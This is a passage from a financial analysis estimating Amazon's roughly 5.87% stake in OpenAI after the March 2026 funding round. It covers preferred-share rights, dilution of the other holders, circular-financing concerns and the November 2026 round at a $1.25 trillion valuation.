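| Amazon's share of the votes | None available | Not disclosed |

For most comparisons, "just under 6% at the March 2026 valuation" is better than 5.87%, because the second decimal suggests more knowledge of OpenAI's share count than outsiders have. The 5.87% figure is useful in further calculations, where rounding too early causes errors. "About 5%" fairly describes what the newspaper reported, but it is too rough for calculations, because moving from 5.87% to 5% adds $148 billion to the implied valuation.

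An OpenAI stock market listing would probably show how large Amazon's stake is. US rules require a company that is going public to name every holder it knows to own more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, with the number of shares and the percentage. At 5.87%, Amazon would be clearly above that threshold, although share sales before the listing could take it below 5%. The registration document would also give the number of shares outstanding, so anyone who knew the size of Amazon's holding could calculate its percentage.

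## Whether the price paid measures what the shares are worth

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation counts every share, including common ones, at the price of a Series C preferred share. If common shares are worth less because they carry fewer rights, the shares together are worth less than $852 billion. The price Amazon paid is also hard to interpret because Amazon announced cloud and product deals with OpenAI on the day it agreed to buy the shares, and either side could have accepted a worse price in one contract for a better one in another.

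### How preferred rights raise a valuation

In the earlier example of an imaginary company, an investor paid $250 for 25 preferred shares out of 125, or $10 each, which gave a post-money valuation of $1,250. Suppose the company will eventually sell for either $125 or $1,875, with equal odds, and the investor has a right to the first $250 of the proceeds. This right is called a liquidation preference, and it is "one-times" because it equals the amount invested.

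If the company sells for $125, the investor takes all of it, or $5 a share, and the common shareholders get nothing. If it sells for $1,875, the investor converts to common stock and every share receives $15. A preferred share is worth $10 on average, which is what the investor paid, but a common share is worth only $7.50. All 125 shares together are worth $1,000, so the $1,250 valuation is 25% too high even though the investor paid a fair price.

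Older shares account for $730 billion of OpenAI's valuation. If they were worth 10% less than Series C shares, the company would be worth $73 billion less. That would put OpenAI's value at $779 billion, and Amazon's 5.87% of the shares would make up 6.4% of it (both calculated). An appraiser would estimate the real gap by listing the company's possible outcomes, working out what each class of share receives in each one, and weighting the results by their likelihood. That requires knowing the exact rights of every class.

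### What is known about the Series C terms

The rights of Series C shares are in a certificate of designation, which a Delaware company files with the state when its board creates a new series of preferred stock. Amazon refers to the certificate in its commitment letter, but neither the letter nor Amazon's first-quarter report gives the size of the liquidation preference or the order in which OpenAI would pay different classes. Any figure for the Series C preference is therefore an assumption unless it comes from the certificate. Delaware keeps these certificates on public file and sells copies, so a reader can probably get the terms.

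Some older investors may have preferences of their own. Delaware approved OpenAI Group's charter on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The charter allowed the company to issue up to 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. These limits are far above the 1.239 billion shares that its March valuation implies, and they don't show how many shares of each kind exist.

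A Delaware board can create a series of shares through a certificate of designation only if the charter gives it that power in advance. The *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade group, describes such a power as unusual for a venture-backed company. OpenAI's board apparently has it, so it might be able to create a later series that ranks ahead of Amazon's, unless the Series C holders have a right to block it.

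### What a preference would be worth in a sale

The table shows a hypothetical case in which all $122 billion of the March 2026 round went into Series C shares with a one-times preference, ranking ahead of every other class. The sale prices are the amounts left for shareholders after OpenAI pays its debts.

| Price for all of OpenAI | Amazon's proceeds if it held common shares | Amazon's proceeds with the assumed preference |
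|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $5.9 billion | $41.0 billion |
| $500 billion | $29.3 billion | $50 billion |
| $852 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | $58.7 billion | $58.7 billion |

All the proceeds given here are calculated. In a $500 billion sale, the preference would get Amazon its full $50 billion back, about $21 billion more than common shares would. That money would come from the older shareholders, who would receive about $356 a share instead of the $404 they would get if everyone held common stock. In a $100 billion sale, there would not be enough money to repay all the Series C investors, so Amazon would share the shortfall with them. Above $852 billion, the preference would make no difference, because Amazon would do better by converting to common stock.

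A stock market listing would end the preference, because Amazon's shares would convert into common stock. According to 钛媒体's summary of Amazon's second-quarter report, any "other liquidity event" would also convert them. That phrase probably refers only to listings, because Amazon's first-quarter report gave a public offering and a direct listing as examples of a "liquidity event" when describing its financing for Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude. If the phrase also included a sale of OpenAI, Amazon might have to convert its shares before the sale and would lose the protection shown in the table.

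The preference is therefore most valuable if OpenAI does badly and never lists. A listing looks more likely than a sale at a low price, so the preference is worth less today and inflates the $852 billion by less. The effect could still be large, because protection against even a small chance of losing most of $730 billion is worth a lot.

### If OpenAI sells shares more cheaply

A struggling OpenAI might raise money at a lower price instead of selling itself. Preferred investors often have protection against this through the conversion price, which determines how many common shares each preferred share becomes:

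common shares per preferred share = original purchase price ÷ conversion price

The two prices normally start out equal, and a cheaper share sale lowers the conversion price.

Under the stricter version, a full ratchet, the conversion price falls all the way to the new sale price. The more common version uses a weighted average:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

Here A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old conversion price, and C is the number it actually bought. A small sale at a low price therefore changes the conversion price only slightly.

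Suppose OpenAI raised $50 billion at $343.84 a share, half what Amazon paid. A would be about 1,239 million shares, B 72.7 million and C 145.4 million. The weighted-average conversion price would fall by 5.3%, to about $651.57. The next table shows the effect on Amazon if every Series C holder received the same adjustment and no other class did.

| Protection | Common shares Amazon would receive | Amazon's stake after the sale |
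|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 million | 5.3% |
| Weighted average | 76.7 million | 5.5% |
| Full ratchet | 145.4 million | 9.3% |

These figures are also calculated. With a full ratchet, Amazon's shares would still be worth $50 billion at the new price, and other shareholders would bear the loss through dilution.

Amazon's letter doesn't specify which formula applies, if any. It refers to a section of the certificate headed "Adjustments to Conversion Price", which might cover only stock splits and similar changes. But the clause that gives Amazon the same adjustment as other Series C holders suggests that OpenAI agreed to some protection against cheaper share sales. The November 2026 round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, more than in March, so it should not have triggered that protection.

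### What Amazon received besides the shares

Amazon's right to buy the commitment shares at the March price was valuable in itself. If OpenAI's shares had risen by 10% before Amazon bought any of the commitment shares, this right would have saved it $3.5 billion. But if OpenAI listed, Amazon would have had to buy even if the market price were below its contract price. Other investors may have had neither the right nor the obligation, so they did not necessarily get the same deal even if they paid the same price per share.

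The commercial contracts are larger than the investment. In February, Amazon and OpenAI jointly announced that they had expanded OpenAI's existing $38 billion agreement to use AWS by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also committed to using about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it needs, based on Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium. The commitment covers Trainium3 and its successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expected to start delivering in 2027.

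Trainium competes with Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs. Amazon is using its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic to attract more Trainium customers, according to 张. The contract also carries some risk for Amazon, since its first-quarter report mentions "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". Amazon did not explain those obligations, but they may give OpenAI some recourse if the chips perform poorly.

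Amazon and OpenAI agreed that AWS would be the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier. They also agreed to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment", software that lets agents keep their memory and context between steps of a task. They planned to offer it through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers customers models from many developers. OpenAI would also help develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products.

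Some of this had reached customers by October. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said it had added GPT-6 Astra and several other OpenAI models to Bedrock. It had also opened a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, a service powered by OpenAI, and signed a new AWS agreement with OpenAI, but it did not give the agreement's value.

Spread evenly, the extra $100 billion would bring AWS $12.5 billion a year, or about 7% of its annualized third-quarter revenue of $184 billion. The full $100 billion equals about 17% of AWS's unfilled orders, which *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) puts at $578 billion. By these percentages (calculated), OpenAI is an important customer but far from the only one.

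Amazon had a financial reason to accept a high share price if it expected to earn enough from these contracts. For example, it could have paid $50 billion for shares worth $45 billion and still gained overall if the contracts brought it more than $5 billion in extra profit. OpenAI could also have accepted a lower share price in return for cheaper computing. The commitment letter mentions an "AWS Private Pricing Addendum", so OpenAI evidently negotiated its own cloud prices. Amazon has not disclosed those prices, so outsiders cannot separate the value of the shares from the value of the other contracts.

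### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then spends heavily on the supplier's products. They object that this can inflate both the supplier's revenue and the customer's valuation.

Amazon records the money it pays for OpenAI shares as an investment, which does not reduce its profit, but it records OpenAI's payments to AWS as revenue. If OpenAI spent $12.5 billion of Amazon's money on AWS in one year, AWS's sales would rise by $12.5 billion without any money from outside the two companies. OpenAI could use the extra computing capacity to argue for a higher valuation in its next funding round, and Amazon could then record a gain on its shares.

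Even if OpenAI spent all of Amazon's $50 billion on AWS, that would account for only 36% of the revenue from the combined $138 billion in contracts. OpenAI would have to get the other $88 billion from customers, lenders or other investors. AWS also has to supply computing capacity in return, and pay for the chips, buildings and electricity.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that customers were taking new AI capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it, according to 鲍. If so, AWS could have sold much of OpenAI's capacity to someone else, and the investment affected who bought the capacity more than how much AWS sold. Jassy has an interest in describing demand this way. Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, another large buyer.

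Amazon's financing for Anthropic is more explicitly circular. After March 2026, Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic in stages, as Amazon delivered computing capacity under their cloud contract. Anthropic can draw the money in exchange for convertible notes or, after it goes public, common stock. The published parts of Amazon's letter with OpenAI do not tie each payment to a delivery of computing capacity.

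Defenders of the valuation often argue that independent financial investors paid the same price. Amazon and the other investors bought under one purchase agreement, which strongly suggests but doesn't prove that they did. But investors can negotiate extra rights in side letters, and Amazon signed a separate "Investment Letter" with OpenAI on the same day.

Even if everyone paid the same price, most of the money came from OpenAI's suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia put up $80 billion of the $122 billion, or 66%. SoftBank supplied another 25%. It already owned OpenAI shares, so it stood to gain from a higher price, though it does not depend on selling OpenAI chips or cloud services as Amazon and Nvidia do. The remaining 10% came from investment firms, wealthy individuals and others, including Microsoft, another cloud supplier.

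The smaller investors' participation is still useful evidence, because a fund with no cloud contract to win had little reason to overpay deliberately. But OpenAI had announced the $730 billion pre-money valuation before it reported their $12 billion investment. Their purchases show that some financial investors would accept the price, but they don't show that OpenAI could have raised the whole $122 billion from such investors at that price. If they bought the same preferred stock as Amazon, the price they paid is also weak evidence of what a common share is worth.

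The criticism is therefore more convincing as a reason to doubt OpenAI's valuation than as an explanation for AWS's growth. Amazon also faces a risk even if no one has inflated anything. If OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of its $50 billion investment at the same time.

### How Amazon values the stake in its accounts

Amazon raises the recorded value of its OpenAI shares only when it observes a new share price, so a year of good business at OpenAI would not change that value. Amazon's accounts are therefore not an independent estimate of what the shares are worth.

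At the end of March 2026, Amazon carried its holdings in private companies, excluding those under the equity method, at $48.1 billion. That included $32.0 billion of Anthropic preferred stock. Subtracting this and the $15.0 billion Amazon had paid for OpenAI shares leaves $1.1 billion for everything else. Three months earlier, before Amazon owned any OpenAI shares, everything else came to $1.4 billion, so Amazon almost certainly carried OpenAI at cost. Its possible loss on OpenAI was larger than the amount it carried, because the loss would also include the $35 billion it had promised.

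Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter. According to Thrift's *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings*, Amazon's 10-Q attributed this mainly to price changes in Anthropic's funding rounds. Amazon had paid OpenAI $28.7 billion by the end of June. The carrying amount of its stake was probably close to that, since there was no sign of a new OpenAI share price in the quarter.

Amazon added the final $21.3 billion in the third quarter, which brought the cost of its stake to $50 billion. It reported operating income of $28.1 billion and net income of $20.7 billion for the quarter, and did not mention a gain on OpenAI when it explained the change in its profit. At the tax rates of the previous two quarters, about 23% to 24%, its profit before tax would have been about $27 billion (calculated). That is slightly below operating income, so it would not include a large gain on OpenAI unless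 losses elsewhere cancelled it out. Amazon probably still carried the stake at about $50 billion on 30 September.

The November 2026 round came after the quarter ended, so any gain from it would belong in Amazon's fourth-quarter accounts. If the new shares carry different rights from Series C, US accounting rules require Amazon to adjust for the difference before using their price to value its stake.

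## How Amazon's stake compares with the other holdings

Amazon is OpenAI's fourth-largest known shareholder. In August 2026 its 5.87% stake was about a quarter the size of Microsoft's and half the size of SoftBank's. 张 called Amazon one of OpenAI's most important outside shareholders. If the Foundation counts as an insider, only Microsoft and SoftBank hold larger outside stakes.

The table lists the main holdings in August. Its middle column counts every share in the $852 billion valuation, including shares that investors had agreed to buy but not yet paid for.

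| Holder | Share in August 2026 (calculated) | Disclosed or reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.1% | about 25% on 30 June 2026 (disclosed) |
| The Foundation | 22.3% | 26% in October 2025 (disclosed) |
| SoftBank | 11.8% | about 13% after its October payment (disclosed) |
| Amazon | 5.87% | about 5% (reported) |
| Nvidia | 3.5%, if it had paid in full | none |
| Other buyers in the March 2026 round | 1.4% | none |
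| Employees, former employees and earlier investors | 30.8% | part of a 47% block in October 2025 (disclosed) |
| Sam Altman | not calculated | no shares (reported) |

The middle column adds up to 98.8%. The missing 1.2% represents shares that SoftBank did not pay for until 1 October. The figures in the right column come from different dates and may use different share counts, so their sum is meaningless.

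### How the March 2026 round diluted earlier holders

OpenAI's existing shares made up $730 billion of the $852 billion post-money valuation. A shareholder that bought nothing in the round therefore kept 730/852, or 85.7%, of its earlier percentage stake.

| Holder | October 2025 (disclosed) | After the March 2026 round (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% |
| The Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
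| Employees and other investors | 47% | 40.3% |
| Buyers in the March 2026 round | none | 14.3% |

Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes each fell by almost four percentage points, although neither sold any shares. Microsoft's older shares still rose in value, from about $135 billion in October to $197 billion at the March price (calculated).

This calculation assumes that all the buyers paid the same price as Amazon, which is very likely because they shared a purchase agreement. It also leaves out what Microsoft bought in the round, because OpenAI named it among the smaller investors without giving an amount. Each $1 billion Microsoft invested would add only 0.12 percentage points to its stake.

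It would be a more serious problem if OpenAI had issued many other shares between October and March. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that SoftBank paid for a large block on 26 December 2025, completing a commitment from March of that year. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), an unsigned web page about OpenAI's shareholders, gives a valuation of $300 billion for that deal, at which $22.5 billion would buy 7.5% of the company. If the October percentages excluded those shares, Microsoft's 27% would have fallen to about 25% by the end of the year.

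Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% in its 10-Q for March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town, so the October total probably already included the shares SoftBank had agreed to buy.

Outside estimates of this kind are rough even when the arithmetic is right. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) wrote that his estimates of technology companies' stakes in AI developers were imperfect because the developers had raised money many times at fast-rising valuations, and because investors had used many kinds of contract, including Microsoft's early exchange of computing power for a share of OpenAI's profits.

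### Microsoft's own figure

Microsoft (2026) reported "an approximate 25% interest on an as-converted basis" in its annual report for the year to June. A company's statement about its own stake is better evidence than an outsider's calculation, so 25% is the better figure for 30 June. It is higher than 23.1% mainly because some investors in the March 2026 round had not yet paid.

At the end of June, Amazon still had $21.3 billion to pay and SoftBank $20 billion. Leaving out the shares they had not yet bought, and assuming everyone else had paid, gives:

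27% × $730 billion ÷ ($852 billion − $41.3 billion) = 24.3%

That explains more than half of the gap between 23.1% and 25%. Rounding could explain the rest, since "roughly 27 percent" in October might have meant 27.4%, which would give 24.7% in June. Microsoft also called the October figure "diluted" but did not use that word for the June one. If the June count leaves out employees' options, that would also make Microsoft's percentage higher.

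Microsoft's percentages may also be out of date when it publishes them, though this is a guess. Its accounting policy allows it to record equity-method investments up to three months late when it cannot get financial information in time. The 25% figure could therefore describe 31 March. By then Amazon had paid $15 billion and SoftBank nothing, and if Nvidia and the smaller investors had paid in full, Microsoft's stake would have been 25.0% (calculated). A delay would also explain why Microsoft was still reporting 27% for March. However, Microsoft's description of its OpenAI stake does not mention a delay, and the policy is about when it records profits and losses.

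Microsoft owned 23% or 24% of OpenAI in August, about four times as much as Amazon. Microsoft's stake had fallen since June because Amazon paid its last $21.3 billion in July and SoftBank paid $10 billion on July 1. Adding the shares they bought to the June count lowers the figure from 25% to about 24%. Starting from the October split and leaving out only SoftBank's final payment gives 23.4%.

Microsoft's 10-Q for the September quarter should have a figure that includes the July payments. Its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, gives OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's profit, a net gain of $207 million for the quarter.

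### The Foundation

Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has announced a percentage for the Foundation's stake since the March 2026 round, so the estimate of 22.3% is based on October's figure of 26%. The value OpenAI gave for the stake in February implied at least 24.7% before the round, which the new shares would have diluted to 21.1%. The Foundation's stake after the round was therefore probably between 21.1% and 22.3%.

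The Foundation valued its equity at about $140.2 billion in its accounts for the end of 2025. That is 28% of the October valuation of $500 billion, but the Foundation held 26% in October and no known purchase could have raised its share. It therefore probably used a higher valuation, which would be about $539 billion (calculated) if it still held 26%. This makes the accounts useful for the value of the stake but not for its percentage.

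None of these percentages includes the Foundation's warrant. In August, Microsoft's stake was one to three percentage points larger than the Foundation's, depending on which estimates are right. If the warrant pays out, the Foundation's stake could eventually become larger than Microsoft's.

### SoftBank

On 27 February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest a further $30 billion in OpenAI through its Vision Fund 2. It expected this to bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank then paid $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). A stock market listing could have brought the October payment forward, as SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) noted, but OpenAI did not list.

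By August, SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion in total (calculated), $34.6 billion of it before 2026. The pre-2026 amount consists of $7.5 billion paid in April 2025, the $22.5 billion paid in December, and $4.6 billion for separate purchases. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* lists $500 million in an October 2024 funding round and $1.5 billion of shares bought from staff, which would account for less than half of the $4.6 billion.

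SoftBank's published percentages make it possible to test the dilution method used for Microsoft and the Foundation. SoftBank put its stake at about 11% after the December payment. The March 2026 round should have diluted that to 9.4%, and $30 billion of new shares should have added 3.5%:

11% × 730/852 + $30 billion ÷ $852 billion = 12.9%

This agrees with the 13% figure from SoftBank, which knew the contract terms and its own share count. In August, SoftBank had paid for only $20 billion of the new shares, so the same method gives 11.8% for that month, or 11.9% if the total leaves out the unpaid shares. Reports that SoftBank owned 13% of OpenAI that summer included shares it did not yet have.

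SoftBank's stake also suggests that Amazon's is above 5%. Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026) still put SoftBank's holding at 13% when it made its final payment in October. If Amazon's shares made up exactly 5% of OpenAI, OpenAI would have so many additional shares that SoftBank's completed holding would be only 11%. Even with the largest possible rounding error in SoftBank's figures, a 13% stake for SoftBank implies at least about 5.5% for Amazon (calculated). This argument is weaker if SoftBank repeated its February estimate in October without checking it against a new share count.

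### Nvidia and the smaller buyers

Nvidia's $30 billion commitment is 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. At the price Amazon paid, it buys about 43.6 million shares, three-fifths of Amazon's holding. Nvidia had also invested $100 million in OpenAI in October 2024, according to *The $852B Cap Table Mess*. At the $157 billion valuation listed there, that would have bought 0.06% of the company, and later rounds would have diluted it to less than 0.05%.

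The 3.5% figure is correct for August only if Nvidia had paid in full by then. OpenAI announced in February what Nvidia had promised, but any payment would appear in Nvidia's quarterly accounts. If Nvidia had paid only $10 billion, for example, it would have held about 1.2%.

Microsoft's June percentage does not show whether Nvidia had paid anything by the end of that month. If Nvidia had paid nothing, Microsoft's stake would have been about 25.2% instead of 24.3% (both calculated), and Microsoft could have described either figure as "approximate 25%".

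The investors who supplied the remaining $12 billion of the March 2026 round received 1.4% of OpenAI, about a quarter as many shares as Amazon received. The individuals who invested through their banks got at least 0.35% between them.

### Employees, earlier investors and Sam Altman

The October split grouped current and former employees with all investors other than Microsoft, and together they held 47% of the company. The March 2026 round reduced the group's share to 40.3%. SoftBank's older shares made up 9.4% of the company, which leaves 30.8% for the rest of the group.

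Some of that belongs to investors from two earlier funding rounds. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* lists a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 at a $157 billion valuation and the $40 billion round in 2025 at $300 billion. SoftBank put $30 billion of its own money into the 2025 round, which leaves up to $10 billion for its co-investors. The investors in these rounds other than SoftBank and Nvidia held about 6% of OpenAI after March 2026 (calculated), assuming that both valuations included the new money and that the recapitalization gave investors ordinary equity in proportion to what they had bought.

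SoftBank's stake partly supports the assumption about proportions. Its $30 billion should have bought 10% at a $300 billion valuation, and after paying in full it reported about 11%, which included its other purchases.

That leaves about 25% of the company for employees, former employees and people who invested before October 2024, so staff can own at most roughly a quarter of OpenAI. As a group, they could own several times as much as Amazon, but their actual share has not been published.

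Employees have also sold about $6.6 billion of shares at the $500 billion valuation, out of up to $10.3 billion that OpenAI authorised, according to *The $852B Cap Table Mess*. The sales moved about 1.3% of the company from staff to investors, but didn't change the total number of shares or the size of the 47% block, which includes both groups.

Only unofficial figures are available for individual funds. The same page lists 1.98% for Thrive Capital, an investment firm that led several of OpenAI's earlier rounds, 0.79% for a16z, and 0.69% for MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi. These figures are not very reliable, since the page puts Thrive's eventual total investment at $1.3 billion in one passage and about $3.5 billion in another. If the percentages are roughly right, though, Thrive owns about a third as much as Amazon, and a16z and MGX own much less.

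Sam Altman reportedly owns no OpenAI shares. The page lists his salary as $76,001 a year and cites a Bloomberg report from September 2024 that he might receive a 7% stake. He had not received one when the recapitalization took effect. A 7% stake would have been worth about $60 billion at the March 2026 price, more than Amazon's holding.

### What each holder paid

Amazon paid nearly four times as much as Microsoft for a stake about a quarter the size. The next table uses each holder's full commitment and its percentage stake after the March 2026 round, with SoftBank's October payment included.

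| Holder | Total commitment | Stake (calculated) | Cost of each 1% (calculated) | Value at the March price (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13.0 billion (disclosed) | 23.1% | $0.56 billion | $197 billion |
| SoftBank | $64.6 billion (disclosed) | 12.9% | $5.0 billion | $110 billion |
| Amazon | $50 billion (disclosed) | 5.87% | $8.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion (disclosed) | 3.5% | $8.5 billion | $30 billion |

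Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it committed by 30 June 2026. GeekWire's earlier figure of $13.8 billion would raise Microsoft's cost per 1% of OpenAI to $0.60 billion. On any of these figures, Amazon paid at least 14 times as much as Microsoft per 1%.

The difference comes from when each company bought, because OpenAI's valuation rose between the purchases. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* reports that Microsoft made its largest investment, $10 billion, in January 2023, when OpenAI was valued at $29 billion. If that valuation included the new money, $10 billion was equivalent to 34% of the company. In March 2026 the same amount bought 1.2%. Later share sales diluted Microsoft's stake, but the share price rose by far more than the stake shrank.

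The 34% is only a guide to the price, because in 2023 Microsoft bought a capped claim on OpenAI's profits rather than ordinary shares. That claim became equity in the recapitalization. Microsoft may also have spent less than $11.9 billion in cash, since Siegler's description of the early deal suggests it supplied part of the investment as computing power.

Microsoft also took a bigger risk. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* puts OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and $20 billion in 2025, so Amazon invested in a far more established business. Microsoft's low price is therefore no evidence that Amazon overpaid. It is fairer to compare Amazon with Nvidia and SoftBank, which bought in the same round and apparently paid the same price.

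SoftBank's average cost is lower than Amazon's because it made more than half of its investment in OpenAI before 2026. The shares it bought then cost about $3.7 billion for each 1% of OpenAI they now represent, compared with $8.5 billion for those it bought in 2026. SoftBank also has to pay interest, which the table leaves out. It borrowed $10 billion for its July payment and funded the October payment from a September bond sale. Newtalk put that sale at $11.1 billion, a world record for high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because lenders consider them riskier. After the last payment, SoftBank had repaid the bridge loans, according to 每经网.

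The table leaves out the Foundation because it received its stake in the recapitalization rather than buying it. Donors had given the nonprofit about $130 million by 2019, according to *The $852B Cap Table Mess*. Its stake was worth about $190 billion at the March 2026 price (calculated).

These companies make money from OpenAI through commercial agreements as well as shares. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice the total it had invested in the company. Its profit from them was smaller because it has to pay for the computing it supplies, but its percentage stake still reflects only a small part of the relationship.

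The two companies' accounts also make their stakes hard to compare. At the end of June, Microsoft recorded all its equity-method investments at a combined $12.0 billion, so its OpenAI stake was recorded at no more than that. Amazon had by then paid $28.7 billion for a far smaller stake, which it probably recorded at close to cost. A reader comparing the balance sheets could wrongly conclude that Amazon owned more of OpenAI than Microsoft did.

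Microsoft's figure is so low because its accounts do not value the stake at the latest share price. Each quarter, Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's own accounts, and records the change as a profit or loss. Microsoft says it uses this method because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage. It would therefore not necessarily receive 23% or 25% of the proceeds if OpenAI were wound up. The method also makes it harder to infer the size of Microsoft's stake from its reported losses.

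### The shareholder table that circulated in April 2026

A capitalization table, or cap table, listing OpenAI's shareholders began to circulate around the start of April 2026. The table itself was labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and "not an official disclosure", though The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026) presented it as a leak. Someone apparently compiled it from public information and guesses, and several of its numbers cannot be right.

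One version gives Amazon 4.66% and Nvidia 3.47%. If both companies paid the same price per share, Amazon's $50 billion would have bought five-thirds as much as Nvidia's $30 billion, so Nvidia's 3.47% would imply 5.78% for Amazon, and Amazon's 4.66% would imply 2.80% for Nvidia. Nvidia's $100 million investment from 2024 is much too small to explain the difference.

The timing of Amazon's payments doesn't explain the 4.66% figure either. By early April, Amazon had paid only $15 billion, which was less than 2% of OpenAI. A 4.66% stake would have been worth about $40 billion at the March valuation, an amount Amazon had neither paid nor promised.

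The table gives Microsoft 26.79%, which looks like its October 2025 stake without the dilution from the March 2026 round. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* applies that percentage to the new $852 billion valuation and gets a stake worth $228 billion, which is $31 billion more than Microsoft's older shares were worth at the March price. The page does the same for the Foundation, with 25.8% and $220 billion.

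The table's figure for Microsoft is close to the 27% or so that Microsoft itself reported for March. But a table that counts the new investors' full commitments has to reduce everyone else's percentage. If Microsoft kept 26.79% and the Foundation 25.8% while the new investors took 14.3%, only 33.1% would be left for employees and other earlier investors, down from 47%. They would have absorbed nearly all the dilution, even though issuing new shares dilutes every existing holder in the same proportion.

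The VC Corner's table lists SoftBank's stake as 11.75% beside its full investment of $64.6 billion, but that percentage is also lower than the 13% SoftBank expected to own after investing that much. The 11.75% is close to SoftBank's stake after two of its three payments, but SoftBank made the second payment in July, three months after the table appeared. The VC Corner puts SoftBank's paper gain at $50 billion. At the March valuation, 11.75% was worth $100 billion, so the gain on $64.6 billion would have been about $35 billion.

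The clearest error appears to be the number of shares. The VC Corner reports 2.6 billion shares for the Foundation alone, more than twice the 1.239 billion that Amazon's contract price implies for the whole company. At $687.69 each, those shares would be worth about $1.8 trillion. A 22.3% stake would be about 276 million shares.

The two counts could match if each Series C share converted into about 9.4 common shares and the table counted only common stock for the Foundation. That is possible, but the usual ratio is one for one. OpenAI's charter allows up to 17.9 billion common shares, and whoever built the table may have used that limit without knowing how many shares the company had issued.

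*The $852B Cap Table Mess* gives more plausible figures for the new investors: 5.88% for Amazon and 3.52% for Nvidia. These do not independently confirm the 5.87% figure, because both could simply be each company's payment divided by OpenAI's valuation. The page also calls Amazon's shares "Series G", but Amazon's contract calls them Series C preferred. The page is still useful as a list of investors to look for in a future registration document, but its percentages for the smaller funds need confirmation from the funds or OpenAI.

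## How the November 2026 round changed the stake, and what could change it next

OpenAI sold more shares in November 2026, at a price about 47% higher than Amazon had paid. On paper, this raised the value of Amazon's holding from $50 billion to about $73 billion. The new shares reduced Amazon's stake by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

About $11 billion had reached OpenAI's accounts by Friday 6 November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment on the funding, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation in a television interview. That valuation is pre-money, so it excludes the $11 billion.

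### A smaller and cheaper round

Investors made the first offer in mid-September, proposing to buy shares at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI believed it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI then reportedly sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in late October after some investors objected to the price (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later, it cut the amount to about $20 billion after AI stocks fell and some investors reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

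Friar said on air that the higher valuation started with a media report and never came from OpenAI. But the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and the *New York Times* all reported that OpenAI wanted $1.4 trillion or more, and two investors put its first request at $1.5 trillion. They probably weren't all repeating one mistake, though OpenAI may have discussed a price with investors without formally asking for it. Friar also had an obvious reason not to describe the final price as a discount. At $1.4 trillion, Amazon's shares would have been worth about $82 billion (calculated), or $9 billion more than at the price OpenAI got.

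The rest of the round was still open at the start of December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and that the *Financial Times* put the money secured at about $11 billion. A social media post from 12 November, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), cited CNBC for a total of $15 billion, which may have included promises as well as payments. The $11 billion figure is better supported because the *Financial Times* spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising and published almost three weeks later.

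Amazon probably did not take part in the round. The investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price joined the first payment, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026). The same report lists SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) among the round's other investors, and Ehsan also names MGX. Neither account mentions Amazon, nor does the *Financial Times* list of expected investors in December. But a small purchase could have gone unnoticed, and Amazon would have needed only about $650 million of the first $11 billion to keep its percentage unchanged (calculated). Its annual report for 2026 may show whether it bought any shares.

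### Amazon's stake at the November price

If OpenAI still had the 1,239 million shares that its March valuation implies, the new price was:

$1.25 trillion ÷ 1,239 million shares = about $1,009 a share

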